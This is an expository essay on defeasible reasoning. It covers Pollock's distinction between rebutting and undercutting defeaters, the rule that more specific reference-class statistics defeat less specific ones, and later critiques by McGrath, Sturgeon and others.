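# Undercutting and Rebutting Defeaters, and the Rule That More Specific Statistics Defeat Less Specific Ones

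## Reasons that further information can take away

In defeasible reasoning, the premises give good reason to accept a conclusion but do not guarantee that it is true. Someone can reason this way without error and still have to give up the conclusion after learning more. Philosophers call a reason of this kind a defeasible reason (older texts use "prima facie reason"), and they call further information that stops it from justifying its conclusion a defeater. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the conclusion false. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the premises support the conclusion, and it leaves open whether the conclusion is true.

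One of the most important undercutting defeaters comes from statistics. A person who knows that most members of a group have some feature may conclude that a particular member has it. That conclusion loses its support if she learns that the member also belongs to a narrower group with different statistics. Most people accept this rule as soon as they hear it, but philosophers and logicians have struggled to state it exactly, and several plausible versions give the wrong result in particular cases.

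### Deductive and defeasible inference

In a deductively valid argument, the premises cannot all be true while the conclusion is false. Carl Hempel's *Deductive Nomological vs. Statistical Explanation* (1962) gives an example: all sodium salts turn a Bunsen flame yellow, and this crystal of rock salt is a sodium salt, so it will turn the flame yellow. If the flame stays blue, one of the premises was false. Adding premises cannot make a valid argument invalid, a property logicians call monotony. In the notation of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-monotonic Logic*, if a conclusion φ follows from a set of premises Σ, then φ also follows from Σ ∪ Σ′, where Σ′ is any further set of premises.

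Defeasible inference lacks this feature, so logicians call it nonmonotonic. In *Defeasible Reasoning*, the American philosopher John Pollock explains that a reasoner can give up the conclusion of a defeasible argument while keeping all its premises, whereas giving up the conclusion of a deductive argument requires her to give up at least one premise.

In one of Pollock's examples, a visitor sees a wall that looks gray and concludes that it is gray. Then he learns that the light in the room is so dim that a white wall would look gray too. The wall still looks gray to him, but that is no longer a good reason to think it is gray.

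In another example, Pollock expects his keys to fall when he drops them because objects usually fall when released. If he learned that a passing tornado could carry them upward, he would withdraw the prediction but still believe that he had released the keys and that objects usually fall when released. His inference follows a pattern called the statistical syllogism, in which one infers defeasibly that c is F from the premises that c is a G and that most Gs are F.

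Such inferences cannot easily be turned into deductions by writing the exceptions into the premises. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* makes this point about laws of nature. A full list of exceptions would make every law unmanageably long, and nobody can list exceptions that nobody has yet met or imagined. A premise ending in "unless something interferes" would be short enough, but a reasoner could apply it only by presuming that nothing interferes, and that presumption is itself defeasible.

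In the same encyclopedia entry, the term covers only inference from rough generalizations that allow exceptions, not scientific induction. Pollock also includes induction and perception, and the cases below require his wider sense.

### How the idea arose

Aristotle discussed reasoning from generalizations that hold only "for the most part", but later logicians concentrated on deduction. The modern history begins in the philosophy of law. In a paper for the Aristotelian Society's 1948–49 session, H. L. A. Hart pointed out that a supposed contract can meet the standard definition of a contract and still fail because of exceptional circumstances such as fraud. *Hart's Critics on Defeasible Concepts and Ascriptivism* (Ronald Loui, 1995) finds there perhaps the first clear statement of defeasibility. Critics attacked much of Hart's paper, and he later withdrew it, but they generally found this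 part the most agreeable. In 1957 Roderick Chisholm brought Hart's term into epistemology. Stephen Toulmin made room for exceptions in the layout of an argument in *The Uses of Argument* (1958). In his best-known example, reproduced in *Evaluating Arguments Based On Toulmin's Scheme*, Harry was born in Bermuda, so he is presumably a British subject, unless both his parents were aliens or he has become a naturalized American. Pollock recalls in an autobiographical essay that he first wrote on the subject in an appendix to his dissertation in 1965. From his first paper on it in 1967 onward, he developed the theory of defeasible reasons and of the two kinds of defeater.

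Researchers in artificial intelligence reached the same idea from a different problem. In 1969 John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes were looking for a formal language in which a program could represent a changing world. They had to decide which conditions an event leaves unchanged, which they called the frame problem, and they needed a presumption that a condition persists unless something changes it. In 1980 McCarthy, Raymond Reiter, and Drew McDermott with Jon Doyle published formal systems for such presumptions, and the field became known as nonmonotonic logic. According to Pollock, these researchers did not know the philosophical literature, and philosophers did not know theirs. He had worked out his own formal semantics by 1979 but did not publish it until 1986, because he doubted that anyone would be interested. He later judged the systems from artificial intelligence to be mathematically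 sophisticated but epistemologically naive, because they could not accommodate the varieties of defeasible reasoning that people actually use. Pollock had a competing theory, and he admits that his account of the subject is "no doubt biased".

### Reference classes and two sorts of probability

Rudolf Carnap (1955), in *Statistical and Inductive Probability*, explains the statistical sense of "probability" as the frequency of a property within a reference class, which statisticians usually call the population. If the probability that an inhabitant of the United States has blood group A is p, then a fraction p of the inhabitants have it. The fraction may well be different in another country. Hans Reichenbach, in *Philosophical Foundations of Probability*, therefore treats probability as a relation and regards a probability statement that leaves out its condition as elliptical.

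The class need not consist of actual cases. Hempel imagines a regular tetrahedron with numbered faces. The probability that it comes to rest on face III is 1/4, and one could still say this if somebody destroyed it before anyone tossed it. Pollock, in *Epistemology*, similarly reads the general probability that a G is F, written prob(F/G), as the proportion of physically possible Gs that would be Fs.

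Pollock supposes that medical researchers put the probability of lactose intolerance at 0.6 for adult males of Slavic descent. With F for lactose intolerance and G for being an adult male of Slavic descent, prob(F/G) = 0.6. This probability is about such men in general, but a doctor usually wants to know about one patient. If the patient is Boris, an adult male of Slavic descent, the probability that he is lactose intolerant is an individual probability, PROB(Fc), where c stands for Boris. It can differ from 0.6 because the doctor may know other relevant things about him, for instance that he drinks a liter of milk a day without trouble.

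An individual probability therefore depends on what somebody knows. Carnap illustrates this with three observers of the same die. An observer who knows only that the die is a perfect cube should give the ace a probability of 1/6. So should an observer who also knows that the die is heavily loaded but has no idea toward which face. An observer who knows that the load favors the ace should give it a higher probability. Carnap treats this kind of probability as a purely logical relation between a hypothesis and a body of evidence. Other philosophers understand individual probabilities differently, but one need not settle that dispute to see why the third observer should bet differently from the first two.

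The step from prob(F/G) to PROB(Fc) is direct inference. *On Inductive Logic* (Carnap 1945) works out the simplest case. The evidence e is that n₁ of the n members of a population have the property M, and the hypothesis h is that a given individual from the population has it. The probability of h on e is r = n₁/n. If 420 of a village's 1,000 inhabitants have blood group A, the probability that a given villager has it is 0.42. This result holds for any measure of confirmation that treats all individuals alike, so it does not depend on the more contestable parts of Carnap's system. It does depend on e, which contains no information about the villager except that she lives in the village.

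### The requirement of total evidence

People belong to many reference classes at once. Patrick Suppes (1966), in *Probabilistic Inference and the Concept of Total Evidence*, considers a man called Jones who belongs to two overlapping age groups. Among people between fifty and sixty, the probability of living at least fifteen more years is r. Among people between fifty-five and sixty-five, it is s, which is smaller than r. Two equally good direct inferences, both from true premises, therefore give Jones different probabilities of living another fifteen years.

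Hempel shows that one can construct such conflicts almost at will. His patient, John Jones, has a streptococcus infection and has received penicillin, and almost all such infections clear up quickly under penicillin. Suppose, for illustration, that 9,500 of 10,000 treated cases clear up quickly and 500 do not. Jones is then almost certain to recover quickly. Now let P* be the class containing Jones's case and the 500 failures. It has at most 501 members, and at least 500 of them are failures. The same form of argument now makes it almost certain that Jones will not recover quickly. If someone objects that the definition of P* names Jones, Hempel replaces the name with an exact list of Jones's height, age, weight, blood pressure and so on. So few people fit the list that nearly every member of the resulting class is still a failure.

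In a deductive argument, if all Fs are G and x is an F, then x cannot also have a property that always excludes G. In a statistical argument, if nearly all Fs are G and x is an F, x can still easily have a property that nearly always excludes G. Weakening the conclusion to "x is almost certain to be G" does not remove the conflict, because the other property supports the conclusion that x is almost certain not to be G.

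Carnap's answer, in *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950), was the requirement of total evidence, under which anyone who applies inductive logic to an actual situation must take as evidence everything relevant that she knows. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap*, he considered this requirement part of the methodology of induction. Inductive logic gives the probability of a hypothesis on any given evidence, and the requirement determines which evidence to use in a practical decision, such as placing a bet or treating a patient. In Suppes's example, neither r nor s is the right number for Jones. Anyone who knows that Jones belongs to both classes knows that he is between fifty-five and sixty, and must reason from that and whatever else she knows about him.

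Suppes is suspicious of the requirement. People forecast the weather, climb stairs and catch balls without listing their evidence, and deductive logic has no comparable rule. The point about deduction seems weak. Extra premises cannot make a valid deduction invalid, so a deductive reasoner can safely ignore some of what she knows. She needs a rule about extra premises only when they can undermine her conclusion. Suppes also diagnoses the conflict from a Bayesian standpoint, on which probabilities measure a person's degrees of belief. Let A be the event that Jones lives at least fifteen more years, B the event that he is between fifty and sixty, and C the event that he is between fifty-five and sixty-five. If a single probability measure P gives B probability 1, then P(A) = P(A|B) = r. If P also gives C probability 1, then P(A) = P(A|C) = s, so r and s must be equal. Suppes argues that the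 conflict arises because r and s come from a measure that applied before anyone learned Jones's age. Learning B produces one new measure, learning C produces another, and the two may give A different probabilities without contradiction.

That removes the paradox, but someone who knows both facts still needs a probability conditional on both. A person with two published mortality tables does not have one, although a Bayesian does in principle, because her degrees of belief cover every combination of circumstances.

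The same trouble faces anyone who tries to meet Carnap's requirement with statistics. She would need the frequency of F among people who share every relevant characteristic that she knows c to have. Twenty yes-or-no facts about a person divide a population into more than a million groups, and for most of them nobody has collected the statistics. Suppes remarks that it may be impossible even to state what one knows about a personal acquaintance. With enough facts, the class shrinks to c alone. The frequency of F in that class is 1 if c has F and 0 if not, so she would have to know already whether c has F, which is what she wanted the statistics to help her judge.

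A workable rule therefore needs some substitute for total evidence. Pollock lets people reason from the statistics they have, but makes the inference defeasible. It is blocked by a specificity defeater, which is knowledge that c belongs to a narrower class with relevantly different statistics, but not by facts about c for which no statistics exist. A simple preference for narrower classes would lead a doctor to choose Hempel's P*, which is narrower than the class of all penicillin cases, and to expect Jones not to recover quickly. Pollock therefore restricts the rule to projectible properties, meaning properties fit for inductive and statistical inference rather than artificially constructed ones. Even so, he concedes, people very often "know too much" to use direct inference, since they may have a statistic for each of two facts about a person but none for the combination.

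The first cases are about undercutting defeaters, both in general and in perception, beliefs about one's own reasons, and an opinion poll. The next cases are about statistical inference, starting with one patient with heart failure and moving to harder choices among reference classes. The last two are about the logic of exceptions and the sentencing of a drug courier.

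## A red-looking object under red light

An object looks red to someone, and she concludes that it is red. Then she learns that red lights are shining on it and that red lights can make things look red when they are not. As Pollock points out in *Justification and Defeat* (1994), it is no longer reasonable for her to infer that the object is red. She needs both pieces of information to have a reason to change her mind. Knowing about the lights would not be enough if she did not know how colored light affects the way things look.

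Learning that the light is red still gives her no reason to think that the object is not red. Pollock (2001) explains in *Defeasible Reasoning with Variable Degrees of Justification* that red objects look red in red light too. Suppose a storeroom holds three red vases and seven white ones, and she picks one at random in the dark. The probability that it is red is 3/10. In white light only the red vases look red, so if hers looks red she can be practically certain that it is. In red light all ten look red, so its appearance is no evidence of its color, and the probability returns to 3/10, where it stood before she saw the vase.

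Suppose instead that a colleague who unpacked the vase in daylight tells her it is white. This testimony is a rebutting defeater, and it would be evidence that the vase isn't red even if she had never seen it. If a label on the shelf describes the vase as red, the lamp has no bearing on the inference from the label, and she may still conclude that the vase is red. The colleague's testimony counts against that inference as well. In his chapter *Defeasible Reasoning*, Pollock treats a rebutting defeater as a defeater for every defeasible inference to the conclusion, and an undercutting defeater as an attack on one particular inference.

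The same contrast appears outside perception. McGrath (2021), in *Undercutting Defeat*, imagines believing, because of a Buzzfeed report, that a public official suborned perjury. Independent reports from two newspapers that the official did not do so would rebut the belief. Learning that Buzzfeed's reporters relied entirely on one anonymous source with personal interests at stake would undercut it, though the official might still be guilty.

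The red lamp resembles a specificity defeater. Most red-looking things are red, but this vase belongs to the narrower class of things that look red under red light, and a smaller proportion of those are red. Pollock, however, does not base the inference from looking red to being red on statistics. In a passage that Prakken and Horty quote in *An appreciation of John Pollock's work on the computational study of argument*, he argues that nobody could discover by induction that red-looking things tend to be red, because collecting the data would require judging colors. On his view, an object's looking red is a reason to believe it is red even without statistics, though statistics about lamps can defeat that reason.

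### The definitions

Pollock and Joseph Cruz stated the definitions in a 1999 book, and both McGrath and Graham and Lyons, in *The Structure of Defeat*, start from them. They apply to a person's mental states, which include experiences as well as beliefs. In slightly simplified wording, with S for the person and ~Q for the denial of Q:

- A state M is a reason for S to believe Q if and only if S could, logically speaking, become justified in believing Q by basing the belief on M.
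- If M is such a reason, another state M* is a defeater for it if and only if S could be in both states at once and the two together are not a reason for S to believe Q.
- A defeater M* is a rebutting defeater if and only if it is a reason for S to believe ~Q.
- Where the reason M is a belief in some proposition P, a defeater M* is an undercutting defeater if and only if it gives S reason to doubt or deny this conditional: P would not be true unless Q were true.
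- Where M is an experience or some other state that is not a belief, the conditional is instead: S would not be in state M unless Q were true.

The requirement that S could be in both states at once prevents every state incompatible with M from trivially counting as a defeater for M. S could not be in M and an incompatible state together, so she could not base a belief on the combined state.

Undercutting needs two versions because an experience is not a premise that someone asserts. A person who reads in a catalogue that a vase is red reasons from a belief about what the catalogue lists. An undercutter gives her reason to doubt that the catalogue would list the vase as red only if it were red. A person who sees the vase may have no beliefs about how it looks to her, and her reason is the experience itself. The lamp gives her reason to deny that she would have this experience only if the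 vase were red, since a white vase would look the same to her under that lamp.

Pollock writes P ⊗ Q for the denial of "P would not be true unless Q were true", and he reads it as "P does not guarantee Q". In the chapter, he adds that he means a guarantee in the present circumstances. In daylight the vase would not look red unless it were red, but under the lamp it would look red even if it were not. If he meant a logical guarantee, anyone who understood what a defeasible reason is would have an undercutter for every defeasible reason.

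McGrath asks whether the short and long readings are equivalent but treats this as a matter of detail. Others have deeper doubts. Demircioglu (2021), in *On the Very Idea of Undercutting Defeat*, argues that nobody has adequately explained how one piece of evidence can destroy the support that another provides. Scott Sturgeon objects that the definition ignores what people believe about the sources of their own beliefs.

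Graham and Lyons object instead that the definition of a defeater is all or nothing. Suppose the lamp is only faintly pink, so that the look of the vase is a weaker reason than before to believe it is red, but still a good enough one. By the definition, the person has no defeater. Graham and Lyons would rather let defeat come in degrees, and they count any reason to believe ~Q as a rebutting defeater, without first requiring it to qualify as a defeater. McGrath also drops this requirement, because he thinks Pollock and Cruz themselves make it redundant. He adds that the shorter definitions work only if everything that meets them is in fact a defeater. That seems doubtful if defeat is all or nothing. A stranger's guess that the vase is white may be a slight reason to think so, but it would still be reasonable to trust a good look in daylight.

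### Defeaters of both kinds

The definitions do not make the two kinds of defeater exclusive, and McGrath notes that one defeater could in principle be both. The Gifford Archives' *Appendix* on Pollock's theory contains what looks like an example, though it uses the case for another purpose. A man at a party introduces himself as Alexander Hamilton. A friend then explains that the man is a practical joker whose real name is Melvin and who always introduces himself as Alexander. This explanation is a reason to think both that his name is not Alexander and that he would have said "Alexander" anyway.

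One could split the friend's remark into a rebutter and an undercutter, but this is harder when a single fact both rebuts and undercuts. Suppose a dealer switches on a red lamp only over white vases, to sell them as red. For a customer who knows this, the lit lamp is a reason to think the vase is white, and it also explains why the vase would look red anyway.

The 1999 definitions also come close to making every rebutter an undercutter. Suppose the colleague convinces her that the vase is white, though it still looks red to her. She can then infer that it looks red without being red, so it is false that it would not look red unless it were red. Pollock offers a way out in his chapter, where he says that an undercutter attacks the inference in some way other than by giving a reason to think the conclusion false. The colleague's testimony bears on the conditional only because it is a reason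 to think the vase is white, so it is purely a rebutter. The dealer's lamp also bears on the conditional independently, because red light makes white vases look red, so it is both a rebutter and an undercutter.

### Herbert, Simon and the swans

A defeater is itself the conclusion of an argument, and further information can defeat that argument too. Pollock's chapter illustrates this with swans. A reasoner has observed a number of swans, all white, and concludes that all swans are white. Herbert, an ornithologist, tells her that not all swans are white. Simon, whom she regards as very reliable, then tells her not to believe Herbert, because Herbert is incompetent. Simon's remark does not make her doubt that Herbert said this. Nor does it give her any reason to think that all swans are white, since an incompetent ornithologist can be right by accident.

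Pollock draws the case as a graph, with statements as its nodes and arrows for the inferences. It contains three arguments:

- In the swan argument, arrows lead from "swan 1 is white", "swan 2 is white" and so on to "all swans are white".
- In Herbert's argument, arrows lead to "not all swans are white" from three premises: ornithologists are reliable about birds, Herbert is an ornithologist, and Herbert says that not all swans are white.
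- In Simon's argument, arrows lead from "Simon is reliable" and "Simon says that Herbert is incompetent" to a statement of the form P ⊗ Q. It denies that an ornithologist's saying this guarantees, in Herbert's case, that it is true.

Thicker arrows show defeat. They run in both directions between "all swans are white" and "not all swans are white" because each rebuts the other. Another thick arrow runs from Simon's conclusion to the arrow for the inference in Herbert's argument, rather than to a statement.

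Pollock then proposes four rules for working out what she should believe:

1. A conclusion is undefeated if and only if it is a starting premise or has at least one undefeated argument in its favor.
2. An argument is undefeated if and only if all its inferences are.
3. If there is an undefeated argument for a defeater of one of an argument's inferences, that argument is defeated.
4. If there is no such undefeated argument, the argument is undefeated.

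Before Herbert speaks, nothing attacks the swan argument, so it is undefeated under rule 4, and she should believe that all swans are white. Once Herbert and Simon have both spoken, nothing attacks Simon's argument, so it is undefeated under rule 4, and Herbert's argument is defeated under rule 3. Herbert's was the only argument against the swan argument, so the swan argument is again undefeated under rule 4. Under rule 1, she should again believe that all swans are white.

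The stage in between, when only Herbert has spoken, is harder. The swan argument and Herbert's argument attack each other, so the rules cannot settle the status of either without first settling the status of the other. If the two are equally strong, she should believe neither conclusion, a situation Pollock calls collective defeat. Rule 4 is wrong in this case, because both arguments are defeated although neither has an undefeated attacker.

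An earlier procedure of Pollock's, which the Gifford Archives page sets out, handles this stage too. Every argument counts as undefeated at level 0. At each later level, an argument is undefeated if nothing that was undefeated at the level before defeats it. The reasoner should accept an argument that stays undefeated from some level onward. If all the arguments are equally strong, the swan case comes out like this:

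| Level | Swan argument, before Simon speaks | Herbert's argument, before Simon speaks | Swan argument, after Simon speaks | Herbert's argument, after Simon speaks | Simon's argument |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | undefeated | undefeated | undefeated | undefeated | undefeated |
| 1 | defeated | defeated | defeated | defeated | undefeated |
| 2 | undefeated | undefeated | undefeated | defeated | undefeated |
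| 3 | defeated | defeated | undefeated | defeated | undefeated |

Before Simon speaks, the two arguments alternate forever, so neither is acceptable. After he speaks, the pattern settles at level 2. According to Prakken and Horty, Pollock later replaced this procedure mainly because of arguments that defeat themselves, such as one that relies on a witness's testimony that he himself is not credible. The swan case contains no such argument.

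Simon's remark makes it reasonable for her to return to her belief about swans, although he has told her nothing about swans. The restored belief rests on the observations that originally supported it, but it also depends on Simon's remaining credible. If she learned that Simon says this about every ornithologist he meets, his argument would be defeated in turn, Herbert's would be reinstated, and she would have to suspend judgment again.

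### Symmetry and strength

Rebutting is symmetrical because contradiction is. If "not all swans are white" is a reason to reject "all swans are white", the reverse also holds, so the observations of white swans are evidence against what Herbert says. Undercutting usually runs in one direction. Simon's conclusion is about whether Herbert is reliable, but Herbert's conclusion is about swans and gives no reason to doubt what Simon says. Similarly, a vase's being red would be no reason to think that the lamp above it is white.

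Two arguments can undercut each other only if each contains a separate attack on the other. In an example from Pollock's 2001 paper, Jones and Smith each say that the other is untrustworthy.

Strength matters so much for rebutting because opposed arguments rebut each other. If all arguments were equally strong, every such pair would tie, and a rebutter could make someone suspend a belief but never adopt the opposite one. Pollock imagines being in a windowless room when Jones comes in and says it is raining, and then Smith comes in and says it is not. If he considers them equally reliable, he should form no belief about the weather. If he considers Jones significantly more reliable, it seems he should believe Jones.

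In Pollock's later systems, as Prakken and Horty describe them, a defeater succeeds only if it is no weaker than its target. When two opposed arguments are equally strong, both are defeated. When one is stronger, it defeats the other. The same threshold applies to undercutters, but an undercutter that is too weak has no effect, whereas a rebutter that is too weak is itself defeated by its target.

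The Gifford Archives page gives an example of testimony that defeats a weak reason but may not defeat a strong one. Someone believes that the moon is sometimes visible from the floor of a deep canyon because he dimly remembers seeing it from there. If he learns that the world's leading expert on deep canyons thinks it never is, he no longer has a good reason for his belief. But if he was in the canyon last night and distinctly remembers seeing the moon, he may still have a good reason, despite the expert's opinion.

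Comparing arguments also requires knowing how strong each whole argument is. Pollock's 2001 paper uses the weakest-link principle, which says that an argument is as strong as its weakest premise or reason. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the swan observations support their conclusion to degree 0.8 and that an ornithologist's word has strength 0.9. If the reasoner is justified only to degree 0.7 in believing that Herbert is an ornithologist, the argument from his word has strength 0.7 and loses to the swan argument. If she checks his credentials and that premise rises to 0.95, the argument from his word has strength 0.9 and wins.

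Pollock was never fully satisfied with his treatment of strength. In his work of the mid-1990s, a defeater weaker than its target had no effect. In the 2001 paper, it reduces the strength of the conclusion, which partly answers Graham and Lyons's complaint about partial defeat. In the later chapter he rejects the older proposal and says only that the newer one, or something close to it, "may be correct". Prakken and Horty add that he always assumed that all reasons can be ranked in a single order of strength. That is a large assumption even in the swan example, where it is far from obvious how many white swans would balance one ornithologist's testimony.

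Some rebutters refute a generalization without having to be weighed against it. If the reasoner goes to Australia and finds a black swan, "this swan is black" entails "not all swans are white". In Pollock's theory only defeasible inferences can be defeated, so no number of white swans can defeat this deductive step. They could at most count against the earlier inference that the bird is black because it looks black, and a good look at a bird will normally outweigh a generalization from other birds.

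### Attacks on a premise

If some of the birds in the original sample turn out to have been white geese, then some of the premises were false. This does not rebut the conclusion, because it gives no reason to think that some swans are not white. It also does not show that observing many white swans is a poor guide to the color of swans in general. Johnson (2013), in *Defeasibility from the perspective of informal logic*, objects that Pollock has no category for such defeaters, although disputing a premise is among the most common ways of attacking an argument. Johnson calls this gap "premise blindness".

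Johnson argues that the omission separates cases that belong together. Someone might infer that Tweety flies because Tweety is a bird and birds fly, and then learn that Tweety is a penguin. If "birds fly" means that most birds fly, the argument was defeasible and the new information defeats it. If it means that all birds fly, the argument was deductively valid and the new information shows that a premise was false. One should reject the argument for the same reason on both readings, but Pollock's categories cover only the first.

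Johnson suspects that Pollock inherited the gap from formal logic, whose teachers traditionally treated the truth of premises as outside their subject. Prakken and Horty offer the simpler explanation that Pollock wanted to know what one can defeasibly infer from a consistent body of information, and so took the information as given. They use a distinction that goes back to the philosopher Nicholas Rescher, between plausible reasoning, which is deductively valid but starts from uncertain premises, and defeasible reasoning, which starts from solid premises and is rational but deductively invalid. Pollock's theory was about defeasible reasoning.

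Pollock's graphs can handle the geese. The observer inferred "This bird is a swan" from how the bird looked, so it is not a starting point of the reasoning. The discovery that the bird was a goose rebuts that inference, and by rule 2 any longer argument that includes it is also defeated. Only starting points are exempt, and Pollock says that in a model of a thinker these should be limited to perceptual input, broadly understood, so the gap is small for one person reviewing her own beliefs. It is larger in a dispute between two people, where one may offer a premise without support and the other may simply deny it. The ASPIC framework, a formal system for representing arguments that Prakken helped to develop, therefore adds attacks on premises as a third kind of attack, besides rebutting and undercutting. Some other writers on formal argumentation use "undercut" for an attack on a premise,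 which is not what Pollock meant.

Bielik (2020) poses a dilemma in *Pollock's Conception of Defeasible Reasoning and the Criticism of Arguments*. Either Pollock's theory applies only to a limited range of arguments, or one must widen the definition of "defeasible" to include deductive arguments, in which case all arguments may be defeasible. The second option seems less troubling if one distinguishes single inferences from whole arguments. A valid deductive step cannot be defeated, but an argument that contains one can still fail if an earlier, defeasible inference is defeated. Pollock would probably not have objected to that result, since he held that all interesting reasoning outside mathematics includes defeasible steps.

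## The milk taster and beliefs about one's own reasons

A woman samples some milk to check whether it has gone off, and concludes that it is fine. She thinks she judges milk by taste alone, but she actually judges it by smell alone. Then someone she trusts tells her that she is having olfactory hallucinations today, so milk could smell fine to her even if it had gone off. The claim is false, but she has no reason to doubt it. Should she still believe that the milk is fine?

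Scott Sturgeon, a philosopher at the University of Birmingham, thinks she may keep her belief. As far as she can tell, her opinion of the milk doesn't depend on how it smells. Yet the news meets Pollock's condition for undercutting an experience, because it gives her reason to deny that the milk would smell this way to her only if it were fine. If she is still justified in her belief, meeting that condition is not enough for defeat.

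This version of the case is McGrath's revision. In the original, from Sturgeon's *Undercutting Defeat & Edgington's Burglar* (2021), the taster relies on a combined experience of taste and smell. When she hears about the hallucinations, she denies that the milk's being fine explains why she had the combined experience. McGrath objects that she has no reason to deny this. She trusts her sense of taste, so she can reason that the milk would not taste as it does unless it were fine. A hallucinated smell changes neither the milk nor its taste, so she would not have had the taste and the smell together unless the milk were fine.

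Another of Sturgeon's examples avoids this objection. A worker sorts two varieties of a product on a conveyor belt. She thinks she tells them apart by sight, but they look the same to her and she does it entirely by smell. Sturgeon thinks that if someone she trusts tells her she is subject to random olfactory hallucinations, she can rationally go on trusting her judgments.

Pollock and Cruz's definition requires an undercutter to be a defeater, but this requirement does not rescue the definition. New information, M*, is a defeater of the original reason, M, if nobody could be justified in the conclusion on the basis of M and M* together. The taster is justified on that basis, so the news about her nose is not a defeater and cannot be an undercutter. But then the news is not a defeater for anyone, including a taster who knows that she judges by smell and who clearly should give up her belief.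 McGrath therefore thinks that anyone who accepts Sturgeon's view must widen the definition so that M* also counts as a defeater if M and M*, together with the belief that one is relying on M, are not a reason to believe the conclusion.

### Because, unless and guarantees

Pollock expressed the link between a reason P and a conclusion Q in more than one way, and Sturgeon shows that the wordings are not equivalent. He distinguishes three claims that an undercutter might give someone reason to deny:

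- P is true because Q is true. (This is Sturgeon's own wording, which he offers as an easier relative of Pollock's.)
- P would not be true unless Q were true. (This is Pollock's usual wording.)
- P's being true guarantees, in the present circumstances, that Q is true. (Pollock offers this as a simpler paraphrase.)

Sturgeon separates them by imagining a dominant system and a weak backup. Suppose a building has mains electricity and an emergency generator, and that today the generator has taken over, though this was very unlikely. The hall light is on because the generator is running. But if the generator had not been running, the mains would almost certainly have kept the light on, so it is false that the light would be off if the generator were not running.

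Now suppose that the generator also powers a green sign, which the mains does not. While the generator supplies the building, the sign must be lit if the light is on. But the sign's being lit is not why the light is on. It is also false that the light would be off if the sign were not lit, since mains power was far more likely, and under it the light would have been on without the sign.

Sturgeon holds that the guarantee is missing in cases like the light and the generator, but present in cases like the light and the sign. This is hard to follow unless "the present circumstances" include the running generator in one case and leave it out in the other. So the paraphrase that Pollock called simpler also needs explaining.

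The choice of wording affects which facts count as undercutters. A falling barometer is a good reason to expect a storm, but it does not fall because a storm is coming. A drop in air pressure causes both. On the "because" wording, anyone who understood this would have an undercutter for every forecast she made with a barometer.

The "unless" wording gives the wrong result for the dealer who switches on a red lamp only over white vases. A customer who knows he does this sees a red-looking vase with the lamp off, so she has excellent reason to believe that it is red. But if the vase had been white, the dealer would have switched on the lamp and it would still have looked red. She therefore has reason to deny that the vase would not look red unless it were red. The "guarantees" wording gives the right result if the present circumstances include the lamp's being off.

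Every wording gives the same result in the milk taster's case. If she believes she is hallucinating the smell, she has reason to deny all three links between the smell and the milk's condition.

### Edgington's burglar

Sturgeon bases his own account on a thought experiment by the philosopher Dorothy Edgington. She described it in an unpublished paper, "Tale of a Bayesian Burglar", which she sent to David Lewis. He wrote an unpublished reply, "Advice to a Bayesian Burglar".

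A burglar wants to break into a house without getting caught. She is confident that she would be caught if the house had an alarm and would get away with it otherwise. She has no opinion yet about whether there is an alarm, but she is about to look and will decide whether to break in based on what she sees.

Some made-up numbers show what happens to her expectations. Suppose she will seem to see an alarm with probability 0.99 if there is one and 0.01 if there is not. If she seems to see one, she will break in with probability 0.02, and if she does not, with probability 0.98. Before she looks, the probability that she will break in, given that there is an alarm, is

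0.99 × 0.02 + 0.01 × 0.98 ≈ 0.03.

Given that there is no alarm, it is

0.01 × 0.02 + 0.99 × 0.98 ≈ 0.97.

She then looks and seems to see an alarm. Both conditional probabilities are now 0.02. Even if the box on the wall turns out to be a birdhouse, seeing it has already deterred her. In Lewis's words, the influence of the alarm on her behavior is "over and done with".

If looking had only made her more confident that there was an alarm, the two conditional probabilities would have stayed at 0.03 and 0.97, so she must also have registered how she formed her new opinion. Sturgeon concludes that people who learn something by looking routinely form a further commitment about what their new belief is based on, and that philosophers have overlooked this because it is so routine.

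The example supports a slightly weaker conclusion. The calculation requires the burglar to take into account that she seemed to see an alarm, and that this affects whether she breaks in. She does not need a view about what her belief in the alarm rests on. Most people who keep track of how things seem to them, and how that affects what they do, will also keep track of what their beliefs rest on, but Sturgeon's account depends on the latter.

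According to that account, believing that a source is untrustworthy about Q undercuts a person's belief in Q if and only if she thinks that her belief rests on that source, or is likely to. What the belief actually rests on makes no difference. Rebutting defeaters don't depend on what she thinks her belief rests on. If a colleague tells the taster that the milk is sour, this counts against her belief whatever she thinks about her nose and tongue.

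Sturgeon thinks his account also removes a puzzle in Pollock's. Pollock held that every defeater defeats by being a reason to believe something. This makes sense for rebutters, because nobody can rationally believe both a claim and its denial. But "this vase is red" is compatible with "its being red is not why it looks red", and someone who has seen a vase under the red lamp and then read an honest label could rationally believe both. It is then unclear why a reason to believe one should defeat a reason to believe the other. On Sturgeon's view, doubt about a source, together with the thought that one is relying on it, undercuts by being a reason to stop relying on that source, not by supporting some further claim.

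If the taster in fact relies on smell, Pollock's condition and Sturgeon's account give different results in two of the four possible cases:

| The sense she hears is unreliable today | The sense she thinks she relies on | Does the news meet Pollock's condition? | Does it undercut her belief, on Sturgeon's account? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smell | Smell | Yes | Yes |
| Smell | Taste | Yes | No |
| Taste | Taste | No | Yes |
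| Taste | Smell | No | No |

### Higher-order defeat

Suppose the taster hears that her sense of taste is unreliable. She thinks she relies on taste, so she should give up her belief about the milk, even though she has never used taste to judge milk. Sturgeon counts this as undercutting. McGrath finds that odd, because the news doesn't affect the connection between her actual reason, the smell, and her conclusion. He attributes the point to Juan Comesaña and proposes a separate category, higher-order defeat, for information that defeats a belief by giving the person who holds it reason to think it rests on an unreliable basis. By definition, this kind of defeat involves thoughts about one's own beliefs.

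Other philosophers also treat higher-order defeat as a separate category. In *Rational Defeat Beyond Belief*, Schechter (2026) lists rebutters, undercutters and higher-order defeaters as three ways evidence can defeat a belief, and argues that emotions and many other mental states can be defeated in the same three ways. De Benedetto and Peruzzi (2026) give the example of a forecaster who believes that today will be sunny and then gets evidence that she is not very reliable, which bears only indirectly on the weather.

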